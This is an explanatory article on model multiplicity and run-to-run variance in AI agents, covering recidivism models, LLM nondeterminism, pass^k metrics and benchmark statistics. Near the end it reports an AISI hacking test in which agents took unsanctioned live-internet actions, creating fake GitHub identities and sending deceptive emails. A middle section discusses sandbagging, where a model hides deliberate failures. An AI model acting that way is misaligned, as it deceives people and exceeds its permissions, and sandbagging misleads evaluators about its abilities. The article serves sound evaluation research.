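Two-class models can disagree on a case only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. On COMPAS, the best linear model was wrong about 33% of the time, so a model with a similar error rate could disagree with it on up to about two-thirds of cases. Among linear models within one percentage point of its error rate, the one that differed most from it disagreed on 17% of cases (the discrepancy), and at least one model disagreed with it on 44% of cases (the ambiguity). Across eight crime data sets, the ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. For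 predictions of violent crime, it was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people.

These figures describe a worst case. To calculate ambiguity, Marx and colleagues took each person in turn and searched for the most accurate model that would reverse that person's prediction. Ordinary training would be unlikely to produce most of these models. When the researchers instead fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties, ambiguity was only 10% and discrepancy was 7%.

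*Rashomon Capacity* (2022) reports results for 100 sampled models with similar test losses. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied records from RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They built 78 simple scoring rules with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups.

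| Study | Data | Models compared | Cases with conflicting predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues | COMPAS | all linear models within 1 point of the best | 44% |
| Marx and colleagues | COMPAS | 1,100 logistic regressions | 10% |
| *Rashomon Capacity* | COMPAS | 100 sampled models | 38% |
| Black and colleagues | Taiwanese credit | 24 networks | 8% |
| Black and colleagues | German credit | 24 networks | 57% |
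| Singh and Castillo | Catalan prison releases | 78 scoring rules | about 30% |

The share grows with the number and variety of models, so the rows aren't directly comparable. It also depends on the size of the data set. The German data set has only 800 records, and removing a single training record produced conflicting predictions for 26% of the test cases.

The chance that one retraining changes a person's result is lower than these percentages suggest. In Catalonia, two randomly chosen models gave the same result for 91% of people. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that two image classifiers that differ only in their seeds generally disagree on almost as many test images as each gets wrong. If the same holds for a two-class model with a 5% error rate, retraining changes the answer for about 5% of people, and each model shares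 about half of its errors with the other.

### Whether such decisions are arbitrary

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with two people from COMPAS. They trained 100 logistic regressions on different resamples of the data. All 100 predicted that the first person would reoffend, but they split evenly on the second. To measure this, the researchers define self-consistency as the chance that two of the models agree about a person. If B₁ of B models predict reoffending and B₀ predict the opposite, it is

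1 − 2B₀B₁/(B(B − 1))

The result is 1 for the first person and 0.495 for the second. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, nearly a quarter of the COMPAS test cases had values close to 0.5.

The second person's prediction depends on which model the developer happened to keep. Nothing in the person's record gives a reason to prefer that model to one that predicts the opposite, so Cooper and colleagues call the decision arbitrary. The developer's explanation of the prediction may be arbitrary too. On the German credit data, Black and colleagues found that the five features that most influenced a prediction in one network included, on average, fewer than two of the top five in another. Fixing the seed only makes the same arbitrary choice repeatable.

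In Catalonia, the models weighted the evidence quite differently but disagreed mostly about people whose risk scores were close to the cutoff. Such borderline cases may be unavoidable with any cutoff, but a developer can decide how to treat them, either by combining several models or by leaving the decision to a person.

### Averaging and abstaining

Taking a majority vote across training runs makes predictions consistent unless the runs are almost evenly split. Suppose 60% of all possible runs predict that an applicant will repay a loan. Two single runs disagree about that applicant 48% of the time, but two separate groups of 101 runs reach different majorities only about 4% of the time. If the runs split exactly in half, the two majorities disagree half the time, however large the groups are. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that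 cost often limits developers to a few models, which leaves more of the inconsistency.

Black and colleagues let a group of models abstain when its vote is not statistically significant. They use the same kind of test as randomized smoothing, but the votes come from separately trained models instead of noisy copies of an input. At the 5% significance level, a group of ten makes a prediction only if at least nine models agree. A group of five always abstains, because even a unanimous vote is not significant at that level.

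With ten or more models, no two groups gave opposite answers on any test case in seven data sets. This is expected because, even if runs split evenly on a case, the chance that at least nine of ten models in one group choose one answer and at least nine of ten in another choose the opposite is about 1 in 4,300. Groups of ten abstained on 3% to 6% of cases in six data sets and on 29% of the German credit cases. Groups of twenty abstained on 1% to 4% and 17%, respectively. Some arbitrariness remains, because one group may abstain where another answers.

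Cooper and colleagues combined models and abstained whenever self-consistency was below 0.75. On the income data, a single random forest had an error rate of 17%. The combined models had an error rate of 8% on the cases they answered, but it would have been close to 40% on the cases they declined. Part of the improvement therefore comes from declining hard cases, which somebody still has to decide. On COMPAS, the same rule would decline almost half the cases. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that under the strictest rule, abstaining whenever any competing model disagrees, the abstention rate would equal the ambiguity.

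Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the models, on the principle that doubt should favor the accused. This reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated as risks from 43% for a typical single model to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for the two groups, barely changed (70.0% to 70.6%). The policy is easy to explain, but its results depend on which models are in the pool, since adding a model can lower a prisoner's score but never raise it.

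### What repeated runs and added noise can reveal

A developer can find people with unstable predictions by training several models and comparing their answers, without knowing which answers are right. Developers can find more of these people by changing the training data as well as the seed, according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026). Comparing error rates by group can miss this problem. The Catalan models had similar error rates across groups but gave different predictions for 30% of people.

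Adding a little noise to the input needs only one trained model, so it takes less compute than training several. It identifies cases close to that model's decision boundary, which should include many of the cases on which other runs disagree, but it won't find all of them. Black and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a network's confidence may not indicate whether networks with different starting weights would agree.

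Neither method would likely expose the pneumothorax failure. Models trained on the same X-rays would probably all learn to rely on chest drains and miss the same patients. Mild pixel noise would leave the drains visible. Digitally removing the drains might reveal the problem, but only a tester who already suspected them would try it. Once a radiologist has labelled the drains, comparing results on X-rays with and without them reveals the failure, using one model and no added noise.

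## Repeated attempts by language models and agents

Training runs differ because each one produces a new model, but a single trained language model can also give different answers to the same prompt. When an agent works through a long task, these differences can determine whether it succeeds.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model normally picks each token at random from weighted candidates. Setting the temperature to zero removes this source of randomness, but commercial models still give varying answers, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

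The remaining variation begins with rounding. Many models calculate in a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in different orders. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then leaves it at 1.

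The order can change because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up the sums. Batch size varies with server load, which users can't control. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), names this varying load as the main reason nearly all language model services are nondeterministic. Another common explanation is that many processor cores work at once and finish in an unpredictable order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls this explanation incomplete. For a fixed amount of work, the software that runs a language model can add numbers in the same order every time.

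A rounding difference changes the text only if it changes which token has the highest score, so it matters when the two leading tokens are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that nondeterminism significantly affected token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but had a negligible effect on those near 0 and 1. With two candidate tokens, a small change in the gap between their scores changes the probability p of either token by about p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

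Once one token differs, the model chooses every later token based on different text, so the two answers can keep diverging, much as two training runs do after a one-bit change. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 setups, combining two types of graphics chip, two chip counts and three batch sizes. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the setups, about the same as tossing a coin for every problem would produce. The length of its answers to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarises these experiments and adds that reasoning models diverged on essentially every problem within about 100 tokens.

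Developers can remove most of this variation, but doing so makes the model less efficient. With 32-bit arithmetic, the same model's accuracy on the competition was identical across the 12 setups. Thinking Machines Lab instead wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), this software made the model 61.5% slower, and a later version reduced the average slowdown to 34.35%.

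Repeatable answers can still be wrong, as Miller's true-or-false example showed. A deterministic model could also change its answer if the user rephrased the prompt slightly.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Let pᵢ be an agent's chance of solving task i in one attempt, N the number of tasks, and suppose that attempts are independent. Then

pass@1 = (1/N) Σ pᵢ

pass@k = (1/N) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

pass^k = (1/N) Σ pᵢᵏ

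Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which matters to a user who can recognise a good result and discard the others. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which matters when nobody checks the work. Two systems can both average 90% and still differ on these measures. If system A always fails the same tasks, its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 90%. If system B fails at random, with an independent 10% chance of failure on each attempt, its pass@5 is 99.999% and its pass^5 is 0.9⁵ = 59%.

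Nobody knows pᵢ exactly, so researchers estimate these measures from m attempts per task. If cᵢ of the m attempts succeeded and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the usual estimates are

pass@k = (1/N) Σ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k)/C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σ C(cᵢ, k)/C(m, k)

The fractions are the shares of possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures or only successes. If an agent solved a task in 9 of 10 attempts, 126 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 0.5. Raising the observed rate of 0.9 to the fifth power gives 0.59. That shortcut overstates pass^k on average, because overestimates of the success rate raise the result by more than equally large underestimates lower it.

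### Sixty thousand attempts at software repairs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much agents' scores vary from run to run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in real software. The agent edits the code to fix each problem, and automated tests check whether the fix works. The researchers ran each combination of three models and two scaffolds ten times at its usual temperature and ten times at temperature zero, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

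Across ten runs of each configuration, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points. Ten draws from a bell curve typically span about three standard deviations, so chance explains gaps of this size without any unusually bad runs. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be luck if it is based on one run of each agent.

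The table gives results for two of the agents, along with two imaginary agents that have the same success rate as the first.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym scaffold | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Imaginary agent that always solves the same tasks | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Imaginary agent with an equal chance on every task | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent scaffold | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

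In a typical set of five attempts, DeepSWE-preview solved 37.4% of the tasks at least once but not every time. It would solve a third of the tasks in a single run, but over five attempts it would solve half at least once and only a sixth all five times. Bjarnason and colleagues give 24.9 percentage points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but that figure is the largest gain from one attempt to five. The gap between pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) and pass^5 (five successes in five) is wider than 24.9 points for both agents in the table.

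Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier. With the nano-agent scaffold, the standard deviation for Qwen3-32B was 0.7 points at its usual temperature and 1.2 at zero, although ten runs are too few to show a real increase. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate with that scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%. At temperature zero, two of its runs typically first differed at token 56 instead of token 5, which still left nearly the whole task for them to diverge.

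In one example at temperature zero, two runs of Qwen3-32B agreed for 93 tokens and then phrased their next step differently. One run searched a single file and later inserted code in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task. Many later choices also differed, so the example does not show that the first difference caused the failure.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed.

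The finding about variance holds despite flawed tests and memorised answers because every run faced the same tasks and tests. A test that rejects every correct solution makes the agent fail each time, and a memorised answer makes it succeed each time, so both reduce the variation between runs. A test that accepts one correct solution and rejects another could increase the variation, because the outcome would depend on which solution the agent happened to write. Some of the variation would then have nothing to do with how well the agent codes.

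### Two years of models

Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 to find out whether reliability has improved along with accuracy. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on work such as browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 tasks in that part of τ-bench because an earlier review had found errors in them. The researchers repeated every task five times, made tools fail at random, tested five paraphrases of each instruction, and changed the format of the data.

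The changed formats, like the faults, caused most models little trouble. Paraphrases caused more, and their effect varied a lot between models, though the latest models did somewhat better. Paraphrases may cause more trouble than faults because a failed tool usually returns an error message, which prompts the agent to try again, while nothing alerts an agent that has misread an instruction.

The consistency score averages (2p̂ − 1)² over the tasks, where p̂ is the share of a task's five attempts that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five attempts have the same outcome, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. Consistency improved little over the two years, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but to vary their order.

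Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Another possible explanation is the formula, which gives a model a consistency score of 1 on a task it always fails. A better model that solves the task half the time has an expected score of only 0.2 with five attempts. Consistency can therefore stay flat or fall as models go from never solving many of a benchmark's tasks to sometimes solving them. Many reasoning models also don't let the user set the temperature to zero, so they ran with their ordinary settings, which weakens the comparison over time. Judging by the results of Bjarnason and colleagues, this may not have mattered much.

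The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and how well a model predicts its own failures. It leaves out safety, which here means avoiding harmful mistakes such as an unauthorised refund. Rabanser and colleagues argue that including safety in the average would hide rare disasters. For example, an agent could behave safely 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm the other 1%. They recommend treating safety as a hard constraint instead.

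Their safety score has the same problem on a smaller scale. It is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, where each violation is rated 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks. A limit that counted only severe violations would distinguish the two agents.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect, and that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Below that level, two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways. The argument answers an objection to the whole approach, that developers could simply work on capability and reliability would follow.

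How far pass^k can fall below the average success rate depends on k, the number of attempts that must all succeed. For a given average success rate p̄, pass^k is lowest, at p̄ᵏ, if every task has the same chance of success. It is highest, at p̄, if the agent always solves the same tasks and always fails the rest. At 90% accuracy, pass^5 can range from 59% to 90%. At 99%, the range is only 95% to 99%, and the objection looks reasonable. But for 100 attempts in a row, the range at 99% accuracy is 37% to 99%. High accuracy on a benchmark also doesn't guarantee success on paraphrased instructions, which the benchmark doesn't contain.

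### Changes that cancel in the average

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran each of five more recent agents five times on 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional work. The benchmark classes every attempt as a pass, a partial success or a failure. The share of tasks whose class changed across the five runs ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the average score over all 50 tasks differed from the originally recorded average by no more than about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others.

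Tasks with a recorded pass tended to get worse results when repeated, and tasks with a recorded failure tended to get better ones. Sediqin and colleagues write that a recorded pass is usually the agent's better run. Chance alone would produce this pattern, since a pass is the highest class and an unstable task can only move down from it.

The researchers also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a larger set of 87 tasks. The model passed 24 of them at least once in five attempts but only 12 every time. About 22% of the variance in its scores came from differences between attempts at the same task, and the rest came from differences between tasks.

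The two experiments gave different estimates of instability. In the full set of 87 tasks, 25.3% changed class, so 50 tasks drawn from them should have included about 13 that changed, but the separate repeat of those 50 found 23. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The researchers balanced the 50 tasks by difficulty and recorded result, which may have brought in more unstable ones, and the model's service may also have changed between the two experiments.

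They found similar instability on Terminal-Bench, where programs check whether an agent has completed a task on a computer's command line. Five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, had 180 recorded passes in total. For 68 of those passes, the agent failed the same task at least once in five runs.

### What makes a computer-use agent unreliable

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) report that a strong agent using GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. To find out why, they changed one condition at a time and ran each task three times. In the table, each cell gives the result before and after the change.

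| Change | Model | pass@1 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic choice of tokens | Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% → 29.3% | 22.2% → 16.6% |
| | OpenCUA | 22.6% → 25.9% | 12.5% → 18.0% |
| | UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% → 29.0% | 15.2% → 20.5% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | GPT-5 | 57.6% → 56.1% | 45.4% → 41.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 67.5% | 61.2% → 55.7% |
| | Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% → 51.6% | 35.7% → 35.5% |
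| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 57.6% → 68.1% | 45.4% → 57.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 73.1% | 61.2% → 67.3% |
| | Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% → 55.5% | 35.7% → 38.2% |

Deterministic decoding, which combined temperature zero with software that gives the same result for any batch size, helped two models and hurt one. If the computer had also behaved identically each time, all three runs would have matched and pass^3 would have equalled pass@1. But pass^3 was well below pass@1 for every model, so much of the remaining variation probably came from the computer, such as how quickly a window opened. The effect of cosmetic changes on Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows that small differences on the screen can matter.

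Clearer instructions raised both measures for all three models. An ambiguous instruction may have several reasonable readings, and an agent that picks a different one each time will pass only sometimes. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, pass^3 rose by more than pass@1, so the agents became more consistent as well as more successful. Kimi 2.5 improved mostly in average success. However, the researchers wrote the clearer instructions using the program that grades the task, so they knew exactly what it would accept, while a real user may not know so precisely what result they want.

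### Success rates and task length

An agent's success rate also depends on how long the task is. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

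A user who needs an 80% success rate rather than 50% must therefore give the model tasks less than a fifth as long. Stricter requirements shorten the tasks much further. METR fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length, and extending the curve through the 50% and 80% horizons gives a 99% horizon of under four minutes. This estimate is rough, because a few faulty tasks or careless errors could dominate the results at such high success rates.

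The 80% horizon doesn't measure consistency because, like any average success rate, it can be the same for a model that always fails the same tasks and one that fails at random.

### Whether failures are systematic or random

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), the researchers ask how very capable AI systems are likely to fail. A system might consistently pursue a goal its developers did not intend, or it might act erratically and pursue no goal at all. To measure this, they split a model's error into two parts:

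error = bias² + variance

The bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and the variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. The researchers define error-incoherence as the total variance divided by the total error. If an attempt counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure, and p is the chance of success, the split is

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

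System A's failures are entirely consistent, so its error-incoherence is 0. For system B it is 0.09/0.1 = 0.9.

Hägele and colleagues sampled Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models at least 30 times on most questions. The tests covered science, general knowledge, software repair and AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer ones were clearly more incoherent, although accuracy was similar. Difficulty therefore can't be the only explanation, but the comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes the variation. Uncertainty between two answers may instead lead a model to write more.

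Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was less clear. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias and variance both fell as the networks grew, but bias fell faster.

Averaging n answers divided the variance by n and left the bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world often can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo an action such as deleting a file and try again.

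Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But error-incoherence is the proportion of error due to variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If a model's chance of success goes from 50% to 90% on every task, squared bias falls from 0.25 to 0.01 and variance from 0.25 to 0.09, so error-incoherence rises from 50% to 90%.

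Other agents' results also fit the prediction poorly. DeepSWE-preview's standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs implies an average variance of about 0.11 per task. Its total error was 0.656, so its error-incoherence was only about 17%. The figure is at most about 23% for the agent that attempted 150 tasks eight times each and never solved 28 of them. By this measure, most of both agents' error was systematic. But pass-or-fail results exaggerate how systematic the error is, because they count an agent as perfectly consistent even if it fails a task in a different way every time. For software repairs, Hägele and colleagues recorded which tests each attempt passed, which reveals some of these differences.

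Their experiments also provide little evidence about wrong goals, because they chose tasks with clear correct answers and believe that the training objectives were not meaningfully misspecified. They point out that if developers train a model towards the wrong objective, the resulting bias could dominate as the model becomes more capable and its other errors shrink. Varied answers don't rule out a consistent goal either. A model that sandbags on a multiple-choice test could pick a different wrong option each time, and the measure would count much of its deliberate failure as incoherence.

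## How many runs are needed and what to report

A score from a single run is uncertain partly because the model might answer the same questions differently next time, which Wang calls prediction noise. It is also uncertain because the test's author could have chosen easier or harder questions, which Wang calls data noise. Repeating the test reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

### What repetition reduces

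In Wang's decomposition of the variance, let D be the part between questions and P the part within them. If a tester asks N questions K times each, the standard error of the average score is

√((D + P/K)/N)

Increasing the number of runs per task, K, shrinks only the contribution of P to the standard error, while increasing the number of tasks, N, shrinks the contributions of both P and D. All of system A's variance is in D, so its standard error on 100 tasks is three points whether each task is run once or a thousand times. All of system B's variance is in P, so running each task nine times instead of once reduces its standard error from three points to one.

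In Miller's imaginary true-or-false test, D is 1/12 and P is 1/6, so asking 100 questions once gives a standard error of 5 points. Asking each question ten times lowers it to 3.2, and further repeats can't bring it below 2.9. Asking 1,000 different questions once takes the same number of answers as the ten repeats and lowers it to 1.6. New questions therefore reduce the error more than the same number of repeated ones, but a good question may take an expert hours to write.

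A tester who cares only about the exact questions in the test can ignore data noise. Wang's examples of such tests are a driving test with published questions and a list of important unsolved problems. Most benchmarks are meant to represent a wider range of work, so data noise matters for them.

Testers often measure prediction noise by running the whole test a few times and taking the standard deviation of the scores. Wang shows that using the results for individual questions is much more accurate. Suppose a model has an even chance on each of 100 questions and answers each one five times. The standard deviation of the five scores will typically be off by about a third. If testers instead calculate the variance of the answers to each question and average it over the questions, their estimate will typically be off by less than 2%. This method assumes that chance errors on different questions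 are independent, so it works for repeated answers from one model but not for repeated training, where one bad run can fail many questions at once.

### Comparing models question by question

Suppose an older model solves 50 of 100 questions and a newer one solves 60. If they answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.25/100 + 0.24/100) = 0.07, or 7 points, and the 10-point gap could easily be due to chance.

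Now suppose they answered the same questions. Both solved 48, neither solved 38, only the newer model solved 12, and only the older one solved 2. If q₁ and q₂ are the shares of questions that only one of the models solved, the variance of the difference on a single question is

q₁ + q₂ − (q₁ − q₂)² = 0.12 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.13

The standard error is √(0.13/100), or 3.6 points, so the same 10-point gap is now 2.8 standard errors and unlikely to be chance.

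Pairing the results this way cancels the variation in question difficulty that both models share. It doesn't cancel prediction noise, because the two models' chance errors are independent. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one answer per question, pairing usually halves the variance of the difference. We would expect this if about half of each model's variance came from question difficulty and the same questions were hard for both.

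After pairing, most of the remaining noise is usually prediction noise, so repeating the test helps considerably. The table gives Wang's estimates for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when models solve about half of them. Each cell is the smallest observed difference that would be statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Comparison | One answer per problem | Average of many answers |
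|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

The repeats can sometimes come from existing training runs. In one experiment, Wang compared two versions of a model as they trained. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging results from five consecutive saved copies of each model raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

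Lowering the temperature does not replace repeated runs because, as in Miller's example, it mainly turns prediction noise into data noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

With enough repeats, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Wang imagines two models taking a true-or-false test, one with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and the other with a 61% chance. Enough answers will show that the second is better, but taking the majority of many answers to each question would bring both models to 100%.

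### Small benchmarks

The 2024 AIME mathematics competition has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. On a test of that size, a model with 50% accuracy has a standard error of √(0.25/30) = 0.09, or nine points, which gives a 95% interval of about 32% to 68%.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on the AIME and two other mathematics tests. They report standard deviations between runs of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on the smallest tests. Independent errors on 30 problems can't produce a standard deviation above about nine points, so the top of that range may instead be the gap between the best and worst runs. When they later ran a larger group of models ten times each, the highest standard deviation on the 2024 AIME was 8.9 points.

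In those later tests, Hochlehnert and colleagues checked published claims that reinforcement learning had improved a small DeepSeek model. The original model scored 28.7% on the 2024 AIME. The developers of OpenRS, one set of models trained this way, had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but its three versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, none significantly better than the original. Another model, DeepScaleR, scored 37.0%. It also beat the original by 8 points on the 2025 competition, which is stronger evidence than more runs on the 2024 problems would be, because using new problems also tests for data noise.

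A third model, FastCuRL, led the original by 7.6 points on the 2024 test and by 4.7 on the 2025 test. The researchers interpret the smaller lead as a sign of overfitting to the 2024 test. But the drop of 2.9 points has a standard error of about 2.9 from prediction noise alone, so it could easily be chance.

They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. That is enough to expose a lucky score but not to confirm a small improvement. With a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, ten runs of each model can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more.

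Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes an even smaller test, in which one configuration of a coding agent led another by 0.054 on five tasks scored from 0 to 1. A lead of 0.300 on one task accounted for the whole difference. After three runs of each configuration, the lead on that task had disappeared and the overall lead was 0.0035 (95% interval −0.0005 to 0.0074). Jarmak averaged the three runs of each task before calculating the interval, leaving five differences to analyse. Treating the 15 results as independent would have overstated the evidence, because three attempts at one task provide little information about other tasks.

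### Detecting a two-point gain

The number of runs needed depends on how much scores vary and how small a gain the tester wants to detect. If the standard deviation between runs is σ and each system runs n times, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold, the true gain δ must be 0.84 standard errors above it. Therefore δ = 2.8σ√(2/n), and

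n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ²

Detecting a gain of 2 points takes about nine runs per system when σ is 1.5 points, which is within the range measured for coding agents. It takes closer to ten if the tester has to estimate σ from the same runs. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs, so a one-point gain takes about 36. With a σ of 5 points, as on the AIME, a two-point gain takes almost 100.

The 80% chance of detecting a real gain is called the power of the comparison. With only one run of each system, the power for a two-point gain would be about 16%. The observed difference would have to exceed 4.2 points to be significant, so any two-point gain the tester detected would look more than twice its real size. Jarmak warns that experiments with low power miss most real effects and exaggerate the ones they find.

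Nine runs are enough only for a claim about the tasks in the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark has 500 tasks and the true gain varies between them with a standard deviation of 20 points. For a claim about similar tasks in general, this adds data noise of 20/√500 = 0.9 points, which reduces the power from 80% to about 42%. Unlimited runs would raise it only to 61%, so the tester would need more tasks to reach 80%.

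Jarmak recommends that, before starting the test, a team choose the smallest gain that would change its decision and measure σ in a pilot. Colas and colleagues, whom Jarmak cites, suggest at least 20 pilot runs. That is more than the nine runs in the example, so a pilot makes most sense when the team will use the same benchmark for many comparisons.

### Failures too rare to appear

If a system fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%, so a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can be about 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

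The trials must be independent. If the 300 trials are 30 prompts each run ten times, and the prompt alone determines whether the model fails, they count as only 30 trials and the limit is about 10%.

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents had acted against real people and organisations during a test of their hacking skills. AISI had run the test 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. The agents created fake GitHub identities and sent deceptive emails, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In its technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), AISI described the attempts as unsuccessful and said it knew of no real-world harm.

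The behaviour appeared in 10 of 122 runs, a rate of 8.2%. At that rate, the chance that it would not appear in a set of ten runs is (112/122)¹⁰, or 42.5%, and it would take about 35 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The 95% interval for the rate is roughly 4.5% to 14%, which puts the chance of missing the behaviour in ten runs between 21% and 63%.

These figures assume that every run was independent and equally risky, which is unlikely. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the runs involved seven models. Of the 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten runs in which they occurred. If AISI split the runs evenly between the models, Mythos 5 misbehaved in about half of its runs, and ten runs of that model would almost certainly have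 revealed the problem, while ten runs of the other models might not have.

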